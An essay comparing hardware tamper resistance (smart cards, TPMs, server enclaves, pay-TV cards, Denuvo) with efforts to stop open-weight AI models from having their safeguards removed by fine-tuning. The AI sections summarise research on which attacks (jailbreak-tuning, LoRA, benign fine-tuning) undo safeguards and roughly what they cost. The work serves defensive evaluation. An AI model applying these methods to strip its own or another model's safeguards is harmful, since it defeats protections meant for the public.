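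Kocher, Jaffe and Jun's *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) described an attack that finds a chip's secret key by measuring the current it draws, without disturbing the chip. The current varies slightly with the data the chip is handling. The difference is too small to see in one measurement, so the attacker records many operations and guesses a small part of the key. The attacker uses the guess to predict whether a certain bit inside the chip was 1 or 0 during each operation, and divides the measurements into two groups accordingly. If the guess is right, the groups' averages still differ after many measurements. If it is wrong, the groups are effectively random, and the difference between their averages shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of measurements.

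By the same formula, if a designer cuts the signal to a tenth of its strength, the attacker needs 100 times as many measurements to reduce the noise to a tenth as well. No practical shielding removes the signal completely, but a chip can also count how often it uses a key and stop before an attacker has enough measurements. Without such defences, the attack was cheap. A suitable measuring device cost less than $400, and Kocher and colleagues had extracted keys from almost 50 products.

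Many chipmakers then added defences against glitches and power analysis. In 2002 Skorobogatov and Anderson, in *Optical Fault Induction Attacks*, showed that an attacker could use light instead. With a $30 second-hand camera flash, they could change any single bit in one part of a chip's memory. The $30 didn't include the laboratory probing workstation they taped the flash to, and their target was an ordinary microcontroller, but they understood that the technique also worked on at least one smart card then on sale. Like Kocher, they delayed announcing the attack until they could offer a defence.

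Skorobogatov and Anderson also compared the costs of older attacks. Probing the inside of a chip took expensive equipment and a fair amount of work on every chip. Power analysis, which is done from outside the chip, took cheaper equipment and some effort to design an attack on each type of device, but each further device of that type then cost little to attack.

### Attacks on stronger chips, 2010 and 2024

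By 2010 a good chip took far more effort to break. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) describes how Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a chip-security company, broke an Infineon chip that computers used to store encryption keys. The chip had light sensors and a fine wire mesh covering that would disable it if anyone cut through. Tarnovsky used a focused ion beam workstation, which can rewire circuits too small to see with an ordinary microscope. The first break took him six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. He could then read out another chip in six or seven hours.

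Accounts differ on how much time and money the first break took. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) gives about nine months, and IEEE Spectrum describes the $200,000 as the price of the laboratory equipment alone. The accounts agree that few people could have done it.

Infineon had known that such an attack was possible. In CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, one of its vice presidents called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". This argument is reasonable when the attacker wants users' secrets, because even with Tarnovsky's method, a spy would have to get hold of each victim's computer and spend most of a day on it with rare equipment. It is weaker when the attacker wants the manufacturer's secrets. According to GCN, someone who copied the manufacturer's code from one chip could use it to make counterfeits.

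In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French company that tests secure chips, broke a later family of Infineon chips without rewiring anything. His main target was the YubiKey, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when they log in. At each login, the chip calculates a digital signature using a secret random number. One step took longer for some numbers than for others, and Roche could detect this difference with an electromagnetic probe and use it to work out the key.

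The research took two years and about €10,000 of equipment, plus a €30,000 oscilloscope that Roche thought he could have done without. A thief would need the device for only a few minutes and then about a day of computing, which better software could reduce to less than an hour. The weakness had been in Infineon's products for 14 years, and evaluators had missed it in about 80 certifications.

The thief would get a copy of one person's key for one account. The thief would often need the victim's password too, would have to open the plastic case and return the device without the owner noticing, and would lose access as soon as the owner revoked the key. NinjaLab therefore advised people to keep using vulnerable YubiKeys. The devices are mainly meant to stop phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their passwords, and they still stop it even if an expert could copy them.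 By the time Roche published, Yubico had switched new YubiKeys to its own cryptographic software, and Infineon had written a fix for its chips.

### Memory attacks on server enclaves, 2025

Similar problems affect much larger processors. An enclave is a protected area where a server runs a program with its data encrypted in memory, so that even the server's owner should not be able to read it. Cloud companies offer enclaves to customers who want to process secrets on someone else's machine, and some people have proposed distributing AI models inside them.

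Three attacks published in 2025 used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. In WireTap and TEE.fail, teams that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded the encrypted data passing through the board. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, which saved time, and the researchers used the repetitions to recover secret keys. WireTap worked on Intel servers with an older type of memory and TEE.fail on newer Intel and AMD servers, each with less than $1,000 of equipment. Battering RAM, from a team that included researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a board costing about $50 to redirect the processor to the wrong parts of memory.

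Kuhn had attacked the Dallas chip in the same place almost thirty years earlier, on the wires between a processor and its encrypted memory. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these enclaves to resist someone with physical access to the memory. That limit is sensible for a server in a guarded data centre, but it does not help a customer who distrusts the data centre's owner. Some of the stolen keys were those a processor uses to prove to remote customers that its enclave is genuine. An attacker with such a key could run a fake enclave on another machine until the manufacturer revoked the key.

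### The European attack-potential score

European evaluators give attacks like these a single score. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the method. The European Commission had not yet made this version legally binding when it came out.

Evaluators score each attack in two phases, identification (the effort needed for the first break) and exploitation (the effort needed to repeat it). They assume that a different person repeats the attack with full written instructions from the first attacker. ENISA calls this a worst case because rival criminal groups may not share what they know.

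Each phase gets points for five factors. In this table the points for identification come before the slash and those for exploitation after it.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0, under a day 1/3, under a week 2/4, under a month 3/6, over a month 5/8 |
| Expertise | None 0/0, proficient 2/2, expert 5/4, experts in several fields 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public 0/0, restricted 2/2, sensitive 4/3, critical 6/5 |
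| Number of samples | Under 10 0/0, under 30 1/2, under 100 2/4, over 100 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0, standard 1/2, specialised 3/4, bespoke 5/6, several bespoke tools 7/8 |

Knowledge of the design means information that the manufacturer protects, and an attack gets more points if it needs a closely guarded secret. Equipment counts as standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000, and bespoke above that. Refinements include an extra step for attacks that would last more than four months and a higher level for the most closely guarded design information. Evaluators can also add up to 9 identification points if they used special test samples that a real attacker would struggle to obtain.

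The evaluators add the points for both phases. A total of 15 or less earns no rating, 16 to 20 means the card resists attackers with basic attack potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 moderate, and 31 or more high. The easiest attack determines the card's rating, so one practical attack worth 20 points would limit a card to the basic level even if it resisted every other attack.

Tarnovsky's attack is a good example, although press reports leave some details unclear. He bought chips in bulk, and this calculation assumes he used between 30 and 99 of them.

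| Factor | What the attack needed | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months, then six or seven hours | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | An expert both times | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| Number of samples | 30 to 99 chips, then one | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | A focused ion beam workstation costing over €200,000 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | 17 | 13 |

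The points add up to 30, so the chip would resist moderate attackers and miss the top band by one point. If the evaluators accepted the extra step for attacks longer than four months, the first entry would score 6 points instead of 5, and the chip would reach 31. Exploitation accounts for 13 of the 30 points. A thief who had Tarnovsky's instructions would save months of work but would still need an expert and an expensive machine.

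If every chip had contained the same master key and Tarnovsky had read it from one of them, he could have included the key in his instructions, and nobody would have needed to attack another chip. ENISA generally awards no exploitation points in such a case, so the score would fall from 30 to 17. That is in the basic band, though another rule suggests that any attack requiring bespoke equipment should rate at least moderate. An open-weight model stripped of its safeguards is like the master key, because others can use a shared copy without repeating the attack.

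Evaluators may also decide that an attack is "not practical", meaning that it takes too long to be useful to the attacker. Any "not practical" entry puts the card in the high band, whatever the other points. ENISA gives the example of a card that contains only its own keys, in a system that deactivates those keys within days of someone reporting the card lost. An attack that takes a week is then useless. If the card contains keys for the whole system, cancelling the card does not help, and an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. When evaluators need a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, about how long a generation of cards lasts.

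The score therefore measures both the card and the system around it. By this measure, a bank could make its cards more secure by answering the phone faster when customers report a theft.

### What a certificate is worth

Card issuers usually want certification at the highest level of attack testing, which Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, found in about 92% of recent smart-card certificates. But evaluators have limited time. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, while Roche spent two years on the EUCLEAK attack. On the 2025 scoring tables, EUCLEAK would probably score in the twenties, since the equipment was not bespoke and a thief could repeat the attack within a day or two. That is below the 31 points required for the top band, yet Infineon's chips had received certificates at that level for years. A certificate is good evidence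 that skilled people failed to find an easy attack in a few months, but it does not prove that none exists.

Scores also go out of date as tools become cheaper. The 2025 CCC talk *Laser Beams & Light Streams* presented a low-budget tool for laser attacks, which many people had thought only governments could afford. ENISA expects to revise its tables as computing power increases and equipment prices fall.

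The method is also awkward for products other than cards. O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack specialists at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, complains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that evaluators use the method for unintended purposes because there are few established alternatives. The tables were designed around physical attacks on simple cards, but phones and other connected devices run complicated software, face attacks over the internet, and often receive fixes over the internet too. His group is working on a better way to score software attacks, and he lists AI agents as a new factor in estimating how long it takes to find a flaw.

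### Pay television and its pirates

Satellite broadcasters had a severe form of the master-key problem. A satellite sends the same scrambled signal to every home, and each subscriber's card has to help unscramble it. A pirate who extracted the necessary secrets from one genuine card could program thousands of blank cards and sell them. Customers had a reason to buy them, because a pirate card let them watch every channel without a subscription. Phone customers, by contrast, gain little by reading the key from their own SIM card, since its main job is to identify them to the network.

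Anderson and Kuhn describe an early pay-TV system in which new cards could receive every channel, and the broadcaster then sent signals to switch off those a customer had not paid for. Customers found a simple way to block these signals, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Later pirates used focused ion beam machines, which cost several million dollars at the time but which anyone could rent from a semiconductor company. Kuhn reports in *Smartcard Hardware Tampering Paper* (1999) that by May 1999 pirates had broken practically every type of smart-card processor used in pay-TV systems. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, Kömmerling and Kuhn thought that the cards of the time offered little protection, but that cheap design changes could make attacks considerably harder.

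The broadcasters' most thorough response was to replace the cards. They posted a new generation to every subscriber and then changed the signal so that the old cards and all their copies stopped working. Pirates then had to break the new cards, but the broadcasters had to pay for a new card for every honest customer.

Between card replacements, broadcasters used electronic countermeasures. These are signals that a genuine card processes normally but that make a pirate card fail, because its program differs from the original in some detail. In the best-known case, the American broadcaster DirecTV spent weeks sending small pieces of program code to its customers' cards. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, it used that code to permanently disable altered cards, about 100,000 of them by contemporary estimates. Pirates eventually found ways round such measures, and the broadcaster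 then prepared new ones.

Broadcasters could keep doing this because a pirate card is useless without new programmes, which only the broadcaster can supply. They did not have to recover the pirate cards or find their owners. The developer of an open-weight model lacks this control over its users, because a downloaded model works without any further signal.

### What chip cards did to fraud

Bank cards originally stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which a criminal could copy onto a blank card in seconds. A chip card uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each payment, so details copied from one payment are not enough to make another payment at a chip terminal. A counterfeiter has to extract the key from the chip or find somewhere that still accepts the stripe.

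UK banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards between 2003 and 2006. Figures from the country's card industry show losses on UK cards before the rollout was complete, at the peak of counterfeiting, and three years after the peak.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7 million | £169.8 million | £36.1 million |
| Online, telephone and mail-order payments | £150.8 million | £328.4 million | £220.9 million |

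Counterfeit fraud rose at first because criminals copied the magnetic stripe, which the new cards still had, and used the counterfeits in countries where shops and cash machines did not check the chip. As more countries adopted chips and banks improved their checks, counterfeit losses fell by 79% in three years. Meanwhile, fraud in online, telephone and mail-order payments more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. The chip does not protect these payments, because the customer gives only the details printed on the card. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because people were buying much more online.

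The United States adopted chip cards later, with a similar pattern. From October 2015, a shop that had not installed chip terminals generally had to cover counterfeit fraud losses itself. Visa reported that at shops that had installed them, counterfeit fraud was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. Federal Reserve figures for all general-purpose cards show that as chips began to spread, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Total card fraud therefore rose by $0.4 billion.

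These figures are strong evidence that chips stop counterfeiting, but much weaker evidence that they reduce fraud overall. Most criminals looked for payments that did not involve the chip, rather than buying ion beam machines to attack it. People who want to misuse AI may likewise choose a less protected model over one with expensive safeguards.

### Why breakable chips kept their value

Anderson and Kuhn advised engineers in 1996 to assume that attackers would break a moderate number of cards, and to make sure this would not be disastrous for the whole system. Bank cards are an example of how to do this.

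The most important measure is to give each card its own keys, so that an attacker who breaks one card learns the method but not the keys to any other. In 1997 Anderson and Kuhn criticised a proposed electronic purse system that did not do this. Each bank would have only 10,000 different secret keys of one kind, however many customers it had. Criminals who collected those keys from cards used in a dishonest shop might soon be able to forge cards for a substantial proportion of the bank's customers.

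Banks can also cancel a card without getting it back. They check most payments with their own computers and can refuse a card that a customer has reported stolen, so the chip only has to protect its key for the few days before that happens. Because cards expire, a weakness discovered today will gradually leave circulation even if the bank does nothing. Issuers can replace a badly broken design sooner, as the broadcasters did.

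Finally, each card is worth only a limited amount, so a thief with the money and skill to break one can usually find an easier crime. Suppose an attack costs $200,000 to develop, as Tarnovsky's did, and a thief can spend $1,000 on each broken card before the bank cancels it. The thief would have to steal and break 200 cards to recover the development cost, and each card would take most of a day in the laboratory.

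An open-weight model has none of these advantages. Its copies are normally identical, nobody can cancel or replace them, and a single break gives the attacker the whole model.

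## What it costs to remove the safeguards of an open-weight model

Since a single break exposes the whole model, its developer wants the first break to take as much work as possible. Researchers usually measure this work in fine-tuning steps, much as laboratories rate safes in minutes. Most safeguards withstand very few steps. According to the UK AI Security Institute, an attacker needs only dozens of training examples and a few minutes to undo current safeguards that developers add by fine-tuning. Two research projects, one in 2024 and one in 2025, reported much better results.

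### TAR and its re-test

Tamirisa and colleagues call their 2024 defence TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. They take a model that already has a simpler safeguard and train it for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps. They want the attacked model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all the words that could come next in a dangerous text. Henderson and colleagues had earlier tried to make the attacked model's predictions as wrong as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested that idea on a chatbot model, it slowed the simulated attacker only for the first few steps.

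The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised version claims only hundreds. The protection also covered chemical weapons and cybersecurity. After the attacks, the protected model averaged 27.1% on the chemical questions and 28.6% on the cybersecurity ones, little better than guessing, while an unprotected model scored 47.8% and 46.4%. The protection lowered the three protected models' scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

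Qi and colleagues took the published TAR model and repeated three of the original attacks with the original code. Fine-tuning involves randomness, such as the order of the training examples, so they ran each attack five times. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those results were within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, not far below the unprotected model's score.

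The original paper had reported an average over 28 attacks, which hid a serious weakness. Twenty of the attacks were variations on fine-tuning with a single dataset. Two used LoRA, a common kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights. Both largely succeeded but made up only a fourteenth of the average, whereas a smart-card evaluator would have based the whole rating on them.

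Qi and colleagues also found that TAR had not removed the dangerous knowledge. They fine-tuned the model on biology texts from the harmless set, which TAR's training was supposed to leave alone, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. The same thing happened with another defence, RepNoise. Its developers had tested it against fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones undid most of its effect. A customer could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

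### Filtering the training data

The filtering method of O'Brien and colleagues has done better in tests so far. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), some on the full training data and others on a filtered version. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers from the dangerous areas of biology. The filtered models substantially resisted up to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. The filtering had no measurable effect on the models' abilities outside biology.

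Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, the unlearning method that O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, but made no difference to the filtered models. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, whereas circuit breaking, like TAR, had only made it harder to reach.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to prevent models from scoring well without the relevant knowledge. On the standard set of multiple-choice questions, someone who always picks the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also added a harder test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test before the attacks.

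O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker supplies the missing information. They prepared 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a biology paper, and gave the models the summary with the question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may not help them much. It could help more if it can explain the paper to someone who would not have understood it.

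They also tried teaching a model false biology. They had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors and mixed the rewritten papers into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

There are other reasons to be cautious about filtering. The models were small and fairly weak, since the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the standard biosecurity questions correctly. Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect measure of a model's ability to help with a weapon. As with TAR, the team that built the models also attacked them, although it has published them so that others can test them too.

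### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared 21 open-weight models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, under the same conditions. They attacked each model in nine ways and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test.

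For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreak prompts. It averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. But plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, and even the weakest of the six malicious fine-tuning methods averaged 0.76. A developer who blocked only the strongest attack would gain very little, because the next one is almost as effective.

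Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models, and most had little effect. TAR lowered the average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The model published by TAR's developers reduced the worst result by 0.12, but it scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the same model without TAR. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

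The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After some adjustment, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This supports the view that defences can make safeguards somewhat harder to remove.

Hossain and colleagues also repeat an observation by Casper and colleagues that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred. TamperBench tested models that refuse harmful requests and did not test data filtering, so its results do not contradict those of O'Brien and colleagues. Still, the history of TAR is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on their 10,000-step figure. Kuo, Smith and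 Yadav found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that recent defences against fine-tuning are also weak against simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

### From steps to dollars

Steps are a poor measure of the work an attack takes, because the work in each step depends on how many texts the attacker processes at once. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 texts per step, while Qi and colleagues used up to 64. An attack of 10,000 steps with 16 texts each has ten times as many steps as an attack of 1,000 steps with 64 texts each, but it processes only 2.5 times as many texts (160,000 compared with 64,000).

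The attacks on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two H200s, powerful processors that many cloud companies rent out. Renting them for those 34 processor-hours would cost about $200 at $6 an hour, or about $100 at $3 an hour. This assumes that the attacker already has the 305 million tokens of text and gets the settings right at the first attempt. The filtered models largely resisted these attacks, so removing the safeguard by fine-tuning alone should cost more. An attacker who can also supply the right documents might spend less.

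The attacks on TAR were cheaper still. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, attacked it and ten other models with 500 steps of 8 texts, each up to 2,048 tokens long. That is at most

500 × 8 × 2,048 ≈ 8.2 million tokens.

At the same price per token, and allowing for TAR's slightly larger model, one such attack costs about $6. If only some attempts succeed, the attacker can expect to pay

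expected cost = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success.

A defence that stops four attempts in five therefore raises the cost only from $6 to $30, which is why the repeated runs by Qi and colleagues matter.

These sums are tiny compared with the cost of training. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on about 1,800 times as many tokens as they used to attack it, so at the same price per token, training would cost about $360,000. Henderson and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would make an attacker prefer to train a new model. So far, the tests have shown resistance to attacks costing up to about 1/1,800 as much as training.

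The cost may be higher for larger models. Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters as the filtered models, so fine-tuning it on the same amount of text might cost around $32,000. The true figure would be lower if Ergo, like many large models, uses only some of its parameters for each token. A larger model could also need more text or less to recover a missing ability. Size does not seem to protect refusal training. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as models with 8 billion.

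For small models, the attacker's time is likely to cost more than the processors. If a skilled engineer charges $100 an hour, one 40-hour week costs $4,000, twenty times the $200 attack. The first break is therefore expensive mainly because someone has to work out how to do it, and AI agents could reduce that part of the cost most.

### An illustrative smart-card score

The European smart-card method can be used to compare the first break with later ones. The following scores for TAR are only an illustration, because the method is for chips, no evaluator has applied it to TAR, and some entries are guesses. The scores assume that a team of experts needs more than a month to find a reliable attack and that every attacker rents processors for less than €10,000. "Access to copies" here corresponds to what card evaluators call the number of samples.

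| Factor | First break | Repeat from written instructions | Repeat by downloading the stripped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Under an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | None: 0 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access to copies | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | None: 0 |
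| Total | 11 | 7 | 0 |

The first break scores 11 points, lower than the 17 for Tarnovsky's attack on the Infineon chip but not negligible. After that, anyone who downloads a stripped copy needs no skill and no special equipment beyond a computer that can run the model, whereas someone who repeated Tarnovsky's attack would still score 13 points for every chip. A developer who looked only at the first total might conclude that TAR keeps out everyone except experts with plenty of time, but the repeat total suggests otherwise.

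If each new attacker has to follow instructions, TAR gets 18 points for the two phases and reaches the basic band. If the first attacker publishes the stripped model, TAR gets 11 points and no rating. Pricing the processors as purchases instead of rentals would raise the totals to 22 and 13, but 13 would still be too low for a rating.

A much tougher safeguard would have the same problem. If breaking it took specialists in several fields more than four months and several custom-built tools, but its design was public, the first break would score 6 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 7 = 20 points. Repeating the break would add no points, so the total would still fall in the basic band.

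The zero in the last column depends on someone sharing the stripped model. If nobody does, other groups have to remove the safeguards themselves. They might still have instructions, since academic researchers usually publish successful attacks so that developers can learn from them.

### What a usable rating would have to fix

Standards for testing physical safes specify details such as the tools and the size of the hole, but researchers who test AI safeguards choose most of the equivalent details themselves. Dahlgren and Muhamed propose a common score. Every 100 steps during an attack, they multiply the model's safety, which is the share of dangerous questions it gets wrong, by its average score on general tests. They then combine the results over the whole attack. TAR finished last of 11 models with 0.145, because it was safe but nearly useless. An ordinary Llama model of the same size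 scored 0.316, and the top scorer, a small Microsoft model, had no special protection against tampering.

This score identifies defences that work by ruining the model. But it does not measure how much an attacker would have to spend, and an unprotected model can score well just by remaining useful. A rating of attack cost would need to specify several other things.

People who test a safe have its drawings, and people who test a model should likewise know how its safeguard works. Qi and colleagues want testers to design attacks specifically against the defence in question. The UK AI Security Institute considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data the two most important ways to manage the risks of open weights. Separate results for beginners and experts would also be useful, since the Booster defence did well against a weak attack and badly against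 a strong one.

AI agents can replace some of the skill needed to remove safeguards, so a rating should name the AI system the testers used and the date of the test. Agents improve so quickly that a model might need a new test every few months.

The attacker's budget should include money, working hours, the amount of training text and the number of attempts. An attack that fails once may succeed on the fifth run or with the fortieth combination of settings. The rating should depend on the successful attack that needed the smallest budget, never on an average.

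A tester can wrongly count an attack as successful when it makes a model agree to anything but damages it so badly that its answers are useless. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%. A tester can also make the opposite mistake and overlook knowledge the model still has. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read its full answers.

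The rules must also specify what the attacker may do besides fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals at much lower cost. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues would get a high rating if the attacker had to extract dangerous facts from the model's own memory, but a low one if the attacker could also supply documents.

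Once all this is settled, a label might certify that a proficient engineer with a named AI agent, $1,000 of computing and 50 attempts could not restore half of the missing ability without losing a tenth of the model's general ability. Like a TL-15 rating, it would not cover an attacker with a larger budget.

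## Game copy protection and the first weeks of sales

A big-budget computer game earns most of its money soon after release, so its publisher can profit from copy protection that lasts only a few months. The best-known example is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, made by the Austrian company Denuvo, a subsidiary of the digital security firm Irdeto. The time crackers take to break it has varied widely over the years, and an economist has used this variation to estimate how much a delay is worth to publishers.

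### How Denuvo ties a game to one machine

When a customer first starts a game, the program combines details of the computer, such as its type of processor, into a fingerprint and sends it to Denuvo's server with proof of purchase. The server sends back a licence ticket, a block of data that works only with that fingerprint. If the customer copies the game and the ticket to a friend's computer, the fingerprint will be different and the game won't run.

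If the program compared the ticket with the fingerprint only once, an attacker could find that comparison and delete it. Older games checked for the original disc in roughly this way, and someone with moderate skills could get past the check in an afternoon, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. Denuvo instead spreads its checks through the program and makes parts of the game depend on their results.

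Suppose, to simplify, that a game uses the number 40 to calculate how high a character jumps. The protected version stores 1,273 and subtracts a second number, which it calculates from the ticket and the fingerprint. On the customer's computer the second number is 1,233, and the character jumps normally. On any other computer the second number is different, so the character may fly off the screen or the game may crash. An attacker who deletes the calculation also loses the 40. They have to work out the correct number, then do the same everywhere else Denuvo has hidden one.

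Denuvo also translates some of the game's code into custom instructions. A virtual machine, a small program inside the game, runs these instructions during play. Ordinary analysis tools cannot read them, so an attacker must first work out how the virtual machine operates. Antipov, in *Почему Denuvo так сложно взломать* ("Why Denuvo is so hard to crack"), describes the whole protection as a chain of linked tasks. An attacker who understands one mechanism still faces hundreds of other checks, as well as false branches in the code.

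Copy protection cannot keep a game locked forever. The program has to do every calculation correctly on a paying customer's computer, so a cracker who buys a copy can watch it run and record the results. Few people have the skill, patience and free time this requires.

### How long the lock lasted

Crackers took about a month to break the first version of Denuvo in 2014, a very long time by the standards of game piracy. An improved version then went uncracked for about a year and a half. By 2017, pirated copies were again appearing on the day of release. Denuvo added another layer of obfuscation around 2018, and each game again took weeks or months to crack until crackers made another breakthrough in 2019. Between 2020 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, apparently only two people were working on cracking Denuvo, under the names Empress and voices38. Most protected games from those years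 stayed uncracked.

Denuvo kept recovering from cracks because it could sell a new version of its protection with the next game. When the Italian group CPY broke version 4.8, the company had already prepared a replacement, TechPowerUp reported. It had also updated a game already on sale, *Marvel vs. Capcom: Infinite*, without announcing it. CPY's work on version 4.8 was of limited use against the replacement, which rival crackers thought different enough to call 5.0.

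In 2017, when Denuvo's copy protection was being cracked quickly, some people thought it had become pointless. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) argued that copy protection makes money by giving the publisher a monopoly while a game is new, and that a one-day monopoly would bring in less than the licence fees, support calls and angry customers cost.

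### What a crack costs the publisher

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital, tried to measure the value of that monopoly. His study, published in the journal *Entertainment Computing*, covered 86 games with Denuvo that came out on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022.

Simply comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games would be misleading. If crackers preferred popular games, for example, cracked games might sell better than the others even though piracy was reducing their sales. Volckmann therefore looked for anything that predicted how soon a game would be cracked. He found that expensive or well-reviewed games were not cracked any faster than others, according to heise online's *Games*, and genre made no difference either. This allowed him to treat the timing of cracks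 as a natural experiment, almost as if each game had lost its protection at a random time.

WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) gives estimates for three points in a game's life, compared with a game whose protection stays intact.

| When crackers break the protection | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
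| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

The loss shrinks because there are fewer sales left to lose. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week that it was available. If that proportion stays roughly the same from week to week, then

total loss ≈ 19% × share of revenue still to come.

A total loss of 5% when piracy begins after six weeks therefore implies that about 26% of the revenue (5 ÷ 19) was still to come and the publisher had already collected the rest.

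Press accounts of the study also give a mean of 15% and a median of 20%, but they differ on what these figures measure. heise online presents them as the share of revenue that games lost when crackers broke their protection. TechSpot describes the 15% as the average share of revenue that Denuvo saved across all the games.

TechSpot's reading fits the other results better. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports that three-quarters of the games were still uncracked after about seven weeks, and half after about five months. A typical game was therefore still uncracked at twelve weeks, and its publisher saved the whole 20% that an immediate crack would have cost, which would make 20% the median saving. Some games were cracked almost at once and their publishers saved little, which would lower the mean to 15%. If the figures were losses, at least half of the cracked games would have lost 20% or more,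 but only games cracked very early lost that much.

The five months are also much longer than the few weeks that Schneier gave a software-only player.

### How far to trust the 20%

Publishers rarely disclose their sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing. These are sensible substitutes, since someone playing a pirated copy does not normally show up in either. But reviews don't show what buyers paid, and many games are sold at a discount within months. The number of players also falls when people finish a game, even if it is still selling well. And if the keenest fans buy first and write most of the reviews, sales will look more concentrated at launch than they were.

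The natural experiment also has limits. With only 86 games, it is hard to rule out a pattern in the cracks, and TechSpot notes that they seemed random only among games that interested the crackers. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so the estimate for a game with no protection depends on the ones that lost it almost immediately. Publishers also tend to pay for Denuvo when they expect a game to sell well, so the 20% may be a reasonable guide for a large publisher's next big release but is of little use for a small studio's game.

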